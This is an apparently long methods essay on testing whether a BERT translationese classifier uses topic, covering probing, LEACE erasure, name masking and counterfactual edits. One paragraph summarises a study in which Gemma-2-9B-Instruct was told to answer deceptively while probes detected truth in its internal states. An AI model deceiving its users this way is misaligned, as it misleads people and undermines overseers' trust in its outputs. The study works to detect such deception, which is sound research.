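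Much of the information came from the pre-trained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues trained networks on the full dataset from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 75–84% to 60–63%. Even with random vectors, the probe still reached 61–71% on networks whose training data never varied in the property, about the same as on networks trained on ordinary samples. Pre-training gives BERT far more than word vectors, so a translationese classifier would probably retain some topic information even if O and T had nothing to do with topic.

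Their last experiment used artificial strings of the letters *a* and *b*. One string "followed" from another if both began with the same letter. The researchers then inserted a *c* after the first letter of some strings, according to four different rules:

- In half of all strings, chosen at random.
- In premises that began with *a*, which was unrelated to the answer.
- In all strings that began with *a*, which partly gave the answer away.
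- In both strings whenever one followed from the other, which gave it away completely.

A probe could detect the *c* well above chance in all four cases, including the one where it was pure noise. Shrinking the LSTM from 600 units to 10 lowered the probe's accuracy but barely changed accuracy on the main task. Spare capacity seems to make a model more likely to encode information the task doesn't need, and a BERT that uses 768 numbers to choose between O and T has plenty. Topic-balanced training resembles the noise condition because topic varies without predicting the label. A probe would probably find topic in a classifier trained that way too, so the difference between the balanced and ordinary classifiers' probe scores is more informative than either score alone.

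Networks don't always encode information that their task doesn't require. The X-ray networks that Brown and colleagues trained to detect fluid around the lungs held little information about age. Ravichander and colleagues argue that a probe's failure can be more meaningful than its success. If a good probe couldn't find topic anywhere in the translationese classifier, the classifier could hardly be using it.

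### Decodable but unused information in transformers

Ravichander and colleagues left transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT, for later work. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed linguistic properties from BERT's internal states and measured the effect on its predictions. According to Truong, they found that how well a probe could detect a property didn't correlate with how much the property mattered to the task.

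In a more recent experiment, a language model gave wrong answers while its internal states contained the right ones. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, prompts that assigned a word such as "apple" to one name and "banana" to another, with filler text after each. The prompt then asked for the first name's word, which came from a list of about 50. With 256 tokens of filler, the model answered only 20% of 800 prompts correctly. For the prompts on which it had chosen a wrong word from the list (about 410, based on the paper's percentages), they trained a linear probe on the final layer to predict the right one.

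| Task | Filler (tokens) | Probe's accuracy when the model chose a wrong word |
|---|---|---|
| Two names, asked for the first | 256 | 74% |
| Two names, asked for the first | 512 | 39% |
| One name reassigned, asked for its first value | 256 | 35% |
| One name reassigned, asked for its first value | 512 | 12% |

Guessing would give 2%. The 74% is the best of the four results, and in the hardest setting the probe usually failed too. In the middle layer, the probe reached only 8% even in the best setting, so the right word became readable only late in the computation. The model could do the task when the prompt made it easier, so lack of ability doesn't explain the errors. With 1,024 tokens of filler, it got none of 400 prompts right, but it got 399 right once the researchers repeated the assignment every 128 tokens.

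These prompts are artificial, and "unused" is a little too strong, because the information may have raised the right word's score without making it the highest. Similarly, topic shifted the ideal classifier's probabilities but rarely changed its answers.

### Removing topic from the vector

To test whether encoded information matters, researchers can delete it and see what happens to the output. The method of Elazar's team is called amnesic probing. Applied to topic, it has these steps:

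1. Run topic-balanced paragraphs through the frozen classifier and store their vectors.
2. Train a linear probe for topic. Its weights define one or more directions in the 768-dimensional space along which topics differ.
3. Remove from each vector its component along those directions. For a direction *v* of length 1 and a vector *h*, this means replacing *h* with *h* − (*v* · *h*)*v*.
4. Train a new probe on the altered vectors and remove the directions it finds. Repeat until a linear probe does no better than guessing.
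5. Pass the altered vectors of test paragraphs through the output layer and compare the O and T answers with the original ones.
6. Do the same after removing an equal number of directions chosen at random.

The last step is a control, since deleting any large part of a vector may harm the classifier. But random directions are a weak control. Removing 19 of them from a 768-dimensional space removes on average only 19/768, or 2.5%, of the variation, while 19 topic directions could account for much more. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* therefore uses a stricter control.

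The random erasures in this 2026 paper remove as much energy from the vectors as the real ones. Erasing negation from the eleventh of BERT's twelve layers shrank the distance between pairs of minimally different sentences by 9.9%, compared with 0.1% for the matched random erasure. For sentiment, the figures were 6.8% and 0.1%.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, show why it also matters which of the probe's directions researchers remove. They told Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when judging whether factual statements were true or false. A probe could detect truth from the model's internal states, and the direction it used was already known to affect the answers. The researchers split the states into 16,384 simpler features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe each state with only a few active features.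 They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

Deleting 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and deleting 54 changed 27%. Deleting 16 features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and deleting random features changed 1%. This comparison favours the shared features, because the researchers had selected them for their influence on the answer. The gap was also smaller on statements not used in the selection (12.2% for the shared features against 8.5% for the probe-only ones). Still, some of the features that ranked highly for the probe had little influence on the model's answers.

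It is easy to check whether removing topic from the translationese classifier's final vector matters. If a topic direction is orthogonal to the weights that separate original text (O) from translated text (T), removing it can't change any of the classifier's predictions.

### Erasure in one step

Amnesic probing may need many rounds, and each one removes more of the vector. *LEACE* (2023) replaced the rounds with a single formula that provably stops every linear classifier from detecting a property, while changing the vectors as little as possible. For a property with two values, such as whether a cluster is mostly O or mostly T, the formula has a simple form. Let *t̂*(*h*) be the best linear estimate of the property from the vector *h*, and *m* the average of that estimate. The altered vector is

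$$h' = h - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h, \hat t)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat t)}\,\big(\hat t(h) - m\big)$$

This subtracts from each component the part that rises and falls with the estimate. Afterwards, the average vector is the same for both groups of clusters, so a linear classifier cannot separate them.

In the earlier example of an ideal classifier with a graded target signal, if erasure removed exactly topic's contribution, accuracy would fall from 0.93 to 0.90 on agreeing paragraphs and rise from 0.86 to 0.90 on conflicting ones. Overall accuracy would barely change, so the results should include accuracy for each group and the change in probability for each paragraph.

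The direction of the change is also informative. If the classifier uses topic as a shortcut, removing topic should shift paragraphs in T-leaning clusters towards O and the others towards T. There is no reason to expect this pattern from general damage to the vector. Tiwari and colleagues saw a similarly one-sided effect when they deleted the shared features. Among 800 statements, 86 answers changed from true to false and only 4 from false to true.

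### Damage to the target signal

Erasure can make a classifier seem to depend on topic even when it contains no topic information. Suppose again that the final vector holds only the verdict on O and T, and that a researcher fits LEACE on the ordinary, unbalanced paragraphs. Some clusters contain a larger share of T paragraphs than others, so their average verdict is closer to T. The clusters differ in no other way, so LEACE has to delete the verdict to remove the difference. Accuracy drops from 92% to 50%, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the classifier relied entirely on topic.

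Fitting the erasure on topic-balanced paragraphs prevents this, because the average verdict is then the same in both groups. It doesn't help when the clusters contain traces of translation, because erasing the clusters also erases some of those traces.

Something like the extreme case seems to have happened in *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026). The paper used LEACE to erase eight features, most of them lists of words such as "superb" and "excellent", from a BERT that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Accuracy fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. Yet rewriting reviews to remove these words while keeping the opinion changed the predicted probability by only 0.67 percentage points on average. The model didn't depend on those particular words, but reviews with "superb" are mostly positive, so the direction that marks the word overlaps with the direction that marks a positive review.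 The result comes from a single training run.

In natural language inference, where the erased features included word overlap and negation, LEACE cost BERT about 15 points of accuracy on MultiNLI. On another inference dataset, accuracy fell from 80.1% to 62.6% for BERT but only from 84.3% to 82.3% for RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT. (The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers had confirmed more of the features as shortcuts in BERT.)

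Results on a test set built to expose reliance on word overlap partly explain the 15-point fall in accuracy on MultiNLI. Before the erasure, BERT was right on over 97% of the examples where one sentence followed from the other, but on only 1% to 10% of the misleading examples, where it didn't, depending on their kind. After the erasure, it was right on only 72% of the first group and 34% to 50% of the second. The erasure weakened the shortcut but also damaged the model's ability to do the task, and the fall on MultiNLI doesn't separate the two effects. Part of the damage probably comes from losing negation, as the findings of Joshi and colleagues would suggest.

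Erasure did better on a collection of online comments labelled toxic or harmless. The features there included mentions of religions, ethnic groups and sexual orientation. Ravuru and Srivastava divided the comments by label and by the group mentioned. On the combination where BERT did worst, LEACE raised accuracy from 59.0% to 65.4%. Mentioning a religion doesn't make a comment toxic, so a model can lose that information and still recognise insults. Spanish place names are probably more like these mentions than like "superb" in a film review. Erasing whole topic clusters is riskier, because nobody knows how many traces of translation they contain.

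### What removal may leave behind

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose one component of the vector is always 0 for speeches about farming, but is +1 for half the speeches about trade and −1 for the other half. Its average is 0 for both topics, so LEACE doesn't change it, but a probe that can square the component will separate the two topics perfectly.

This matters less at the final vector, because the classifier's output layer is also linear, than in earlier layers. The layers after those are nonlinear and might use what the erasure left. They can also recover the topic from the vectors of individual words, since "Bilbao" is still in the paragraph. *LEACE* addresses this by erasing the property at every layer, a procedure called concept scrubbing, and uses it to measure how much language models rely on parts of speech. Each additional erasure adds to the risk of damaging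 other information.

Stronger removal methods have their own problems. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) tried methods that also remove quadratic information, which would include the kind in the farming and trade example. All of them backfired in some experiments, and the paper advises caution with them, but it found LEACE reliable for making features harder to learn. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) argues that, in general, a more powerful intervention may do more collateral damage and makes it harder to attribute a change in the output to the property of interest.

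Erasing topic is also harder to interpret than erasing a yes-or-no property. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for methods of explaining language models, uses LEACE only for properties that can be absent, such as a symptom in a medical text. It treats erasure as ill-defined for gender or occupation, where the alternative to one value is another value. Every speech is about something, so a vector without a topic doesn't correspond to any real paragraph. LEACE can still make the averages of the 20 clusters equal, but the result shows what the classifier does when topic information is missing. Under the earlier definition, whether the classifier uses topic depends on what it does when a speech about Spain is changed to be about Germany.

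### How reliable the interventions are

Canby and colleagues measured how well such interventions work on BERT. BERT had to fill the blank in sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb has to agree with "boy", not "keys". An ideal intervention on the subject's number would completely change what BERT encodes about "boy" and leave what it encodes about "keys" unchanged. To check this, Canby and colleagues trained separate validation probes on sentences not used to design the interventions.

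They call the first requirement completeness, *C*, and the second selectivity, *S*. After a perfect removal, the validation probe should be undecided, with equal probabilities for all *k* values of the property. If δ is the distance between the probe's actual probabilities *P* and this even split *U*, then completeness and overall reliability *R* are

$$C = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta(P, U), \qquad R = \frac{2CS}{C + S}$$

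If the probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.8 after the removal, the distance from an even split is 0.3, so *C* = 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. Even with a selectivity of 0.9, reliability is only about 0.55. The formula penalises an imbalance between completeness and selectivity because an intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity and no completeness, and would otherwise score well.

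None of the six methods tested was reliable in every layer. Linear methods worked better in the later layers, and nonlinear ones in the early and middle layers. Methods that remove a property were far less reliable than counterfactual methods, which change its value, for example from singular to plural. The more reliable interventions also changed BERT's predictions more, so a weak effect may mean that the intervention failed, not that BERT doesn't use the property. Both removal methods, including the iterative procedure used in amnesic probing, are older than LEACE, so the exact results may not apply to it.

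These findings favour replacing topic over erasing it. Researchers could take the vector of a speech from a T-leaning cluster, move it across the probe's dividing line to the side of the O-leaning clusters, and see whether the probability of O rises. They would need one validation probe to confirm that the encoded topic had changed and another to confirm that traces of translation had survived. The second is hard to build because its only available labels are O and T themselves. A probe for particular traces, such as the share of verbs in the simple past, would be a partial substitute. Even then, the altered vector might be one that no actual speech would produce, in which case the classifier's response would be poor evidence of how it treats real paragraphs.

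## Testing use by changing the texts

A person can read an altered paragraph to check whether it still makes sense, which isn't possible with an altered vector. Tests on texts also match the definition of use, because they change the classifier's input and record its predictions. The easiest tests compare groups of existing paragraphs without editing them, but these groups may differ in more than topic.

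### Agreeing and conflicting paragraphs

The first test needs only a classifier's existing predictions. Researchers find each cluster's majority label on the training paragraphs, divide the test paragraphs into agreeing and conflicting ones, and compute the accuracy for each group, whereas Borah and colleagues report only overall accuracy. A classifier that uses topic should do better on the agreeing paragraphs, by about seven points in the earlier ideal example. With 6,000 test paragraphs, a gap that large would be easy to detect, because the standard error of the difference would be about 0.8 points, or somewhat more since paragraphs from the same speech aren't independent.

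Extra mistakes on conflicting paragraphs would be harder to explain, because these paragraphs may be difficult for reasons unrelated to topic. A German member who speaks about Cuba may quote Spanish documents, so the original speech contains real traces of translation. Someone translating a budget debate may reuse official German phrases, so the translation contains few traces. Even a classifier that ignored topic would make extra mistakes on both.

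The way the clusters are formed can also produce a gap. Suppose the clusters lean towards O or T only because translators favour certain verb forms. An O paragraph in a T-leaning cluster is then there because it contains those forms, which also make it resemble a translation.

The graded target signal *z* from the earlier example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a classifier answers T whenever *z* is positive and is right 90% of the time. Suppose also that a paragraph's cluster leans towards T whenever *z* plus random noise is positive, with enough noise that the leaning matches the label 62% of the time. The classifier uses no topic information, and the clusters contain none. Its accuracy is still about 0.93 on agreeing paragraphs and 0.86 on conflicting ones, which matches the ideal classifier that uses topic to two decimals.

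If the ordinary classifier does worse on conflicting paragraphs than on agreeing ones, a second classifier without access to the subject matter would help explain the gap. The BERT that Borah and colleagues trained on part-of-speech tags alone could serve this purpose. If it also did worse on conflicting paragraphs, they would probably be harder to classify even without topic cues. Researchers could then pair agreeing and conflicting paragraphs to which the tag-only classifier gives the same probability of T, and check whether the ordinary classifier still does worse on the conflicting ones. Any remaining gap could come from topic or from traces of translation in word choice, which the tags don't record.

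Ravuru and Srivastava ran a comparison of this kind in natural language inference, using ten surface features that each correlate with one of the answers, such as a negation in the second sentence. For each feature, they took examples where the associated answer was wrong and tested whether the model gave that answer more often when the feature was present than when it was absent. Both BERT and RoBERTa did so for all ten features. But when the researchers edited the features out of the texts, they confirmed an effect for only nine on BERT and six on RoBERTa. They had warned that other properties of the examples could also raise the error rate.

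### Topics absent from training

Researchers can also test a classifier on topics that were not in its training data. Anything it learned about which labels are more common in which topics is then much less useful.

Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, did this with a popular collection of real and fake news. The 21,417 real articles all came from the news agency Reuters, and the 23,481 fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Verma removed duplicates and the agency's name, then trained a linear classifier on the words and word pairs in each article. On a random test set it had an F1 score of 0.99. (F1 is high only if a classifier finds most of the fake articles and rarely flags real ones.)

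Each article also had a subject label. Verma retrained the classifier on some subjects and tested it on others. For example, it learned from real articles about politics and then had to recognise real articles about world news. Its F1 score fell to 0.81.

Most of that fall came from a drop in the share of fake articles, from 46% in the random test set to 12% in the new one, because F1 depends on this share. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of fake articles and wrongly flags 5% of real ones. If 46% of the articles are fake, its F1 score is 0.95. If only 12% are, a much larger part of the articles it flags are real, and the score is 0.82, although the classifier is no worse at judging either kind. Verma corrected for this by sampling the real articles so that 46% of the test set was fake again. The score was then 0.94, so the new topics accounted for only about 5 points of the 18-point fall.

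DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, did worse, with an F1 score of 0.999 on the random test set and 0.69 on the new topics after the same correction. Its precision and recall before the correction imply that it labeled about 77% of the real articles fake. Four more training runs gave similar results. Testing DistilBERT on held-back articles from the training topics did not reveal the problem, because it scored 0.9995 on them.

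Verma also reports average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks fake articles above real ones. This measure depends on the share of fakes, although Verma treats it as unaffected. A split by date allows a fairer comparison, because 11% of its test articles were fake. The linear classifier's average precision was 0.996 on later articles and 0.948 on new topics, and DistilBERT's was 0.9999 and 0.871. The share of fakes therefore doesn't explain the drop on new topics. Verma acknowledges that the subject labels also separate publications and parts of publications, so the drop may not come from topic alone.

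With the translationese data, researchers could train on 15 of the 20 LDA clusters and test on the other five. They should report accuracy separately for O and T, since the five clusters may not contain equal numbers of each. High accuracy would show that the classifier can label texts without having learned whether their clusters are mostly O or mostly T. It wouldn't rule out place names as a cue, because "Bilbao" can come up in a debate on any subject. A drop in accuracy would also be ambiguous, because unfamiliar vocabulary could make the traces of translation harder to recognise.

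Comparing agreeing and conflicting paragraphs would make this test more informative. A classifier that has never trained on a cluster can't have learned directly which way it leans. Suppose the gap in accuracy is seven points when the five clusters are part of the training data and one point when they aren't. The classifier had then probably learned their leanings. If the gap is the same in both cases, the conflicting paragraphs are probably just harder. (Similar clusters in the training data could still give the classifier a hint.)

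### New translations of the same speeches

*An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (Valentini, Wright and colleagues, 2026) tested translationese classifiers on texts of a kind they hadn't been trained on. The classifiers were support vector machines with surface features such as function words and sequences of parts of speech. They distinguished German originals from human translations of English texts with 99.79% accuracy. This task was easier than Borah and colleagues' because each text had about 2,000 tokens instead of 80.

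The new texts were machine translations of the same speeches that the human translators had translated. The English classifier classified 90% of the Google Translate versions as translated, and the German one did so for all the versions made by the language models Gemini and Llama. Valentini and colleagues conclude that the classifier seems to detect artefacts of translation, not just quirks of the dataset or of individual translators.

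The result is good evidence about the translators, because the translator changed while the speeches stayed the same. But their topics also stayed the same, so a classifier that relied entirely on topic would have passed too. The classifier here uses surface features, so it is less likely to have relied on topic than BERT, which reads every word.

Valentini and colleagues also trained new classifiers on a filtered version of the parliamentary corpus, limited to speeches by confirmed native speakers. Accuracy fell to 96.66% for German, possibly because the training set shrank from 3,200 texts per class to 1,244. It also fell for English, from 99.36% to 94.16%, even though that training set stayed at 3,200 texts per class. The unfiltered corpus may therefore contain cues that have little to do with translation.

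Another result suggests the same thing. The first English classifier labelled some English texts written by language models as translated, while the one trained on filtered data did so rarely or never. Valentini and colleagues think the first classifier may have been responding to noise specific to its dataset. Running that classifier on the filtered speeches would have tested this directly, but they report accuracy on those speeches only for the new classifiers.

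### Masking the names

In the second half of their paper, Borah and colleagues edited the paragraphs. They used a name tagger, a program that finds names in a text, and replaced each name with a tag for a person, a place or an organisation. They fine-tuned one BERT on the original paragraphs and another on paragraphs with the names replaced, then tested each on both kinds. In a separate experiment, they replaced every word with its part of speech.

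| Training paragraphs | Test paragraphs | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.92 | 0.91–0.93 |
| Ordinary | Names masked | 0.90 | 0.90–0.91 |
| Names masked | Ordinary | 0.89 | 0.89–0.90 |
| Names masked | Names masked | 0.89 | 0.88–0.89 |
| Parts of speech only | Parts of speech only | 0.78 | 0.77–0.79 |

The first two rows come from the same classifier, so they show how far its accuracy depends on the masked names. Masking them lowers accuracy by about two points. Part of the loss may come from the tags, which the researchers had added to BERT's vocabulary but which were not in this classifier's training data. On the other hand, accuracy does not reflect changed answers that cancel out, as most did in the earlier ideal example. Borah and colleagues could have shown much more by reporting how many answers changed when they masked the names, and in which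 direction.

The classifier trained and tested on masked paragraphs reached 0.89, so BERT can learn to detect translations very accurately without the masked names. This doesn't show how much the first classifier used names, because the second could learn to rely on other cues instead. Some of those cues may also be about topic, such as words for fishing or a particular industry.

Masking the names in the training texts but not in the test texts avoids the problem of unfamiliar tags. Both classifiers are then tested on the same ordinary German, but only one was trained with the names visible. Their scores differ by about three points. The classifier trained on masked texts did no better on test paragraphs with names than on masked ones, as one would expect if it had never learned which names go with which label.

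On masked paragraphs, the classifier trained on ordinary text (0.90) did slightly better than the one trained on masked text (0.89). This is surprising, because if it had relied on names instead of learning other cues, it should have done worse. The names that the tagger missed may explain the result. "Bilbao" could be masked in one paragraph and left in another, and the classifier trained on ordinary text had learned from every occurrence, so it could make better use of those that remained. The difference could also be due to chance in training, which the intervals don't account for because they reflect only the choice of test paragraphs.

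On 800 hand-labelled sentences from the parliament, the tagger found only 42% of the names (recall 0.42), and about a third of what it marked wasn't a correctly identified name (precision 0.65). If it did equally well on the paragraphs, more than half the names stayed in the "masked" texts, and the two-point loss understates the effect of names.

The number of masked names also looks too high. Borah and colleagues count about 288,000 names in 42,260 paragraphs, or 6.8 per paragraph. The hand-labelled sentences contain 433 names, about one for every two sentences, so a paragraph of 80 tokens should have perhaps two. They may have counted pieces of words instead of whole names. If the tagger did mask that much, some of the lost accuracy came from masking ordinary words.

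Borah and colleagues conclude that this kind of topic information accounts for a small part of BERT's performance. That is plausible for the names their tagger found, but a text's other words also indicate its topic. For example, a speech about olive growing still mentions olives after its names are masked.

After masking, no place names remained among the twenty words with the highest attribution scores towards T. (The next section discusses how far such scores can be trusted.) Verbs in the simple past, including "besuchte" ("visited") and "schrieb" ("wrote"), became more prominent, which fits the idea that translators chose a more written style. But the list also contains topic words such as "priester" ("priest") and "planeten" ("planets"), and the list for O contains "stahl" ("steel") and "alpen" ("Alps"). Even a verb can reflect both style and topic. For example, "starb" ("died") is in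 the simple past, and it is also more likely to appear in a speech about violence than in one about milk prices.

### What parts of speech can and can't tell us

Replacing every word with its part of speech removes nearly all the subject matter. The tags can still record that a name or foreign word is present, but they don't distinguish "Bilbao" from "Stuttgart". An accuracy of 0.78 is well above the topic floor of 0.62, so BERT can learn a good deal about translation from grammar alone. Borah and colleagues found that postpositions and relative pronouns pushed this model towards T, and adverbs towards O. The hand-built features of Pylypenko and colleagues, which also mostly describe form, gave a similar accuracy of 0.762 on this language pair.

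The remaining 14 points, between 0.78 and 0.92, should not all be attributed to topic, because turning words into tags also removes traces of translation in the vocabulary, such as a translator's preference for one connective over another. The model trained on tags also had 6 layers instead of 12 and was pre-trained on only 1.5 million sentences of tags from the German Wikipedia, whereas the ordinary BERT was pre-trained on far more text.

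The result also shows that BERT can learn the target signal, but not whether the ordinary classifier uses it. A BERT that sees only grammar learns to use grammatical traces because it has no other option. The ordinary classifier might rely on those traces or on easier cues in the words. The part-of-speech experiment supports reliance on grammar about as much as the topic classifier supports reliance on the easier cues.

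### Editing one feature at a time

A more precise test changes one property of a text, leaves the rest as it was, and produces something that still reads normally. Ravuru and Srivastava built an automatic system for doing this. It works in stages:

1. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that might correlate with the answer. It writes each pattern as a one-line program that returns true or false for any text.
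2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that correlate with an answer in one part of the data and again in another.
3. For each remaining pattern, GPT-4o makes a small edit that removes it without changing the correct answer.
4. The program checks that the pattern is gone, and a different language model checks that the correct answer is the same.
5. The classifier reads both versions. The pattern counts as used if removing it lowers the probability of the associated answer by more than 3 percentage points on average and the change is statistically significant.

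A person who checked 100 accepted edits found that 94 preserved the correct answer and 98 had removed the pattern properly.

The table gives some of the results for natural language inference. The odds ratio compares the odds of an answer with and without the pattern.

| Pattern | Associated answer | Odds ratio | Change in probability (points) | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Follows | 3.5 | −15.0 | BERT and RoBERTa |
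| Second sentence more than 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.3 | −11.1 | BERT and RoBERTa |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | BERT and RoBERTa |
| "All" or "always" in one sentence, "no" or "never" in the other | Contradiction | 8.1 | −10.1 | BERT only |
| "Always" or "every" in the first, "never" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | Neither |

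Patterns with a high odds ratio didn't have larger effects than the others. BERT and RoBERTa had trained on the same data, with the same correlations, but RoBERTa showed no clear response to three patterns that BERT used.

In general, a strong correlation doesn't guarantee use, but the last row, which Ravuru and Srivastava take as proof of this, is weak evidence for it. The average change of 7.4 points is more than twice their threshold, and the pattern failed only because the change wasn't statistically significant. The pattern is rare, so they had only 27 edited examples, and they estimate that the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of this size. The RoBERTa results are more convincing because the changes stayed below 3 points and came from 47 to 78 examples per pattern.

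A test of use can't identify a shortcut on its own, as their results for online comments show. The models had to label each comment toxic or harmless, and all ten patterns had large effects on both models. Removing religious terms lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 points, and removing insults such as "idiot" lowered it by 67, but only the reaction to religious terms is a mistake. The edits often removed several patterns at once, so each figure is an upper limit on that pattern's effect.

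### Film reviews and what an edit holds fixed

This system produced the film-review edits mentioned earlier, which removed words such as "superb" and barely changed BERT's predictions. It tested five patterns in one set of reviews and eight in another. Nearly all of them were lists of such words, and none had a significant effect. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this result correct, because words of praise and blame express what the label measures and so aren't shortcuts. In an appendix, they also describe these patterns as correlations the models have learned to ignore.

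The second description is too strong. The edits had to preserve the sentiment of each review, so an edit that removed "superb" had to replace it with something equally positive, unless the rest of the review was positive enough without it. A classifier that only counts positive and negative words would give the same output if an edit replaced "superb" with "outstanding". It would therefore pass the test for "superb", and for every other word, even though it uses only sentiment words.

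The same mistake is easy to make with topic. Suppose someone replaces "Bilbao" with "San Sebastián" to keep the paragraph natural, and the classifier's answer doesn't change. The classifier may still rely heavily on signs that a speech is about Spain, because the edit left those signs in place. An edit that tests whether the classifier uses topic has to change the topic and should leave the traces of translation unchanged.

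Measuring an effect in probability can also make it look smaller than it is, because removing a cue barely changes the probability when the classifier is already very sure. If a cue contributes 2 to the log-odds, the scale on which the ideal classifier added up its evidence, removing it from a review with log-odds of 6 lowers the probability from 0.998 to 0.982. Removing it from a review with log-odds of 1 lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.27. Long reviews contain a lot of evidence, so changes in log-odds would have been more informative than changes in probability. A BERT that is right on 92% of paragraphs is probably very sure about many of them too.

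Ravuru and Srivastava state that their method does not cover topic, because no simple program can decide what a text is about. But their system can handle patterns such as a list of Spanish place names. Testing the parts of topic that such patterns don't capture requires a different kind of edit.

### Translating originals into Spanish and back

Researchers could translate a German original into Spanish and back into German. The result is a translation, but its content should stay the same. A classifier that detects translation should therefore change its answer from O to T, while one that goes by topic shouldn't. Swapping place names instead changes part of the topic and leaves the sentence structure and verb forms alone.

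| Test paragraph | Answer based only on traces of translation | Answer based only on place names |
|---|---|---|
| German original | O | O |
| The same original after translation into Spanish and back | T | O |
| The same original with Spanish place names | O | T |
| A translation from Spanish with German place names | T | O |

A real classifier will probably use both topic and signs of translation, so how much each edit shifts its output matters more than whether the answer flips. The earlier ideal classifier with a graded target signal gives a rough standard for comparison. Turning an original into a translation raises that classifier's log-odds for T by about 6.6 on average, and turning the topic cue from O to T raises them by about 1.0. If changing the place names shifted BERT's output as much as translation did, BERT would be relying on topic far more than the ideal classifier does.

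Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, tested whether language models that grade texts prefer translated ones. For each of 30 languages, they took 200 examples from a reading-comprehension dataset and paired each human-written answer with a version that had been translated into another language and back by machine. The model had to choose the better of the two. They showed it every pair in both orders and counted only the cases where it chose the same version twice. GPT-4o had little preference for translated text in widely used languages but a much stronger one in languages with few digital resources. Because the two versions were supposed to have the same content, a difference in topic couldn't easily explain the preference.

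For the translationese classifier, the biggest difficulty is that machines and professional translators leave different traces. If BERT still labelled a text O after the round trip, it might be relying on topic, or it might have learned only the traces that human translators leave. Valentini and colleagues' classifiers recognised machine translations after training only on human ones, which is encouraging, but those test texts also had the topics of the translated class, so topic could explain part of their success. A safer check would be to pay professional translators to take a few hundred paragraphs through the round trip and compare the results.

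Researchers may not need machine translation for the first half of the round trip. The parliament's own translators put German speeches into Spanish, so where the corpus includes these versions, researchers only have to translate them back. They should choose the system for this step carefully, because the parliamentary proceedings are a standard source of training data for machine translation, and a system that has memorised them might reproduce the German original almost word for word. The classifier would then effectively be reading the original again, so an unchanged prediction would be uninformative.

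Translation software also changes things that are neither topic nor traces of a translator's work. It would probably write "dass" where the old speeches have "daß", and it might drop bullet points. The bullet point had the highest attribution score for O in the masked experiment, so removing it could push a paragraph towards T and make the classifier seem to detect translation. Researchers could convert all texts to the new spelling beforehand and leave out paragraphs with bullet points or other unusual marks.

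Researchers could measure any remaining side effects by putting T paragraphs through the same process. These paragraphs are translations both before and after, so any average change in their log-odds comes from something other than becoming a translation, such as the software's style. This control is imperfect because a second translation may add more traces of translation. They should also compare names and numbers before and after to check that the content stayed the same.

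### Swapping place names

The swap needs a list of pairs, such as Bilbao and Stuttgart, Spain and Germany, or the adjectives "spanisch" and "deutsch". A program can replace every name on the list, whereas the name tagger missed half of the names. The two names in a pair should be about equally common in German, because a name's rarity alone may affect BERT.

Some of the edited paragraphs will be absurd. A speech that thanks the Spanish king would thank the king of Germany, and the classifier's response to such a text is weak evidence of how it treats real ones. Swapping names within a country provides a comparison, since replacing Bilbao with Seville disturbs a paragraph in much the same way but leaves it Spanish. If that changes the log-odds as much as replacing Bilbao with Stuttgart does, the classifier is reacting to the disturbance or to individual names, not to the country.

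Place names can also carry some translationese. German has its own names for some Spanish places, such as "Saragossa" for Zaragoza, and a translator may be more likely to keep the Spanish form than someone writing originally in German. The name could then be legitimate evidence that a text is translated. Using only places with the same name in both languages, such as Madrid and Bilbao, avoids this problem.

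A clear effect from the swap would show that the classifier uses place names. No effect would leave open whether it uses other subject matter, since a speech about Andalusian olive growers is still about olives after its place names are replaced with Bavarian ones. A language model could rewrite the whole speech to be about German dairy farmers, but it might add traces of translation. Valentini and colleagues' German classifier labelled as translated 60% of the texts that Gemini wrote directly in German, and 38% of Llama's. German speakers could instead rewrite the speeches by hand, with instructions to change the nouns and keep the sentence structure and verb tenses. That would limit the test to a few hundred paragraphs, which should still be enough to detect an effect as large as those in natural language inference.

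## Testing shortcut learning by changing the training data

Editing a text shows what a trained classifier uses, but not why it learned to use it. Suppose the translationese classifier raises its probability of T when "Stuttgart" is changed to "Bilbao". It may have learned this because Spanish places were more common in the T paragraphs. Or pre-trained BERT may represent "Bilbao" much like other foreign words, which translators might use more often whatever the subject. The edit would have the same effect in either case.

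If BERT learned topic as a shortcut from its training data, the same BERT should use topic less when trained on data where topic and label are less correlated, and more when they are more correlated. The direct test is to train classifiers on datasets that differ only in this correlation. Brown and colleagues did this for age in X-ray classifiers, using two versions of their data. With four versions, researchers could also see how strong the correlation has to be before BERT responds to it.

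### Four training sets

The experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers set aside part of the corpus and use it to sort the topic clusters into an O-leaning and a T-leaning group. These paragraphs don't appear in the training or test data, so luck in those data can't decide which group a cluster belongs to.
2. From other speeches, they draw four training sets of equal size. A paragraph's topic group predicts its label 50% of the time in the first set, 62% in the second, 80% in the third and 95% in the fourth.
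3. They fine-tune BERT on each set several times, with a new random seed and a freshly drawn sample each time, and keep all other settings the same.
4. They test every classifier on one balanced set of paragraphs, in which each cluster contains equal numbers of O and T.

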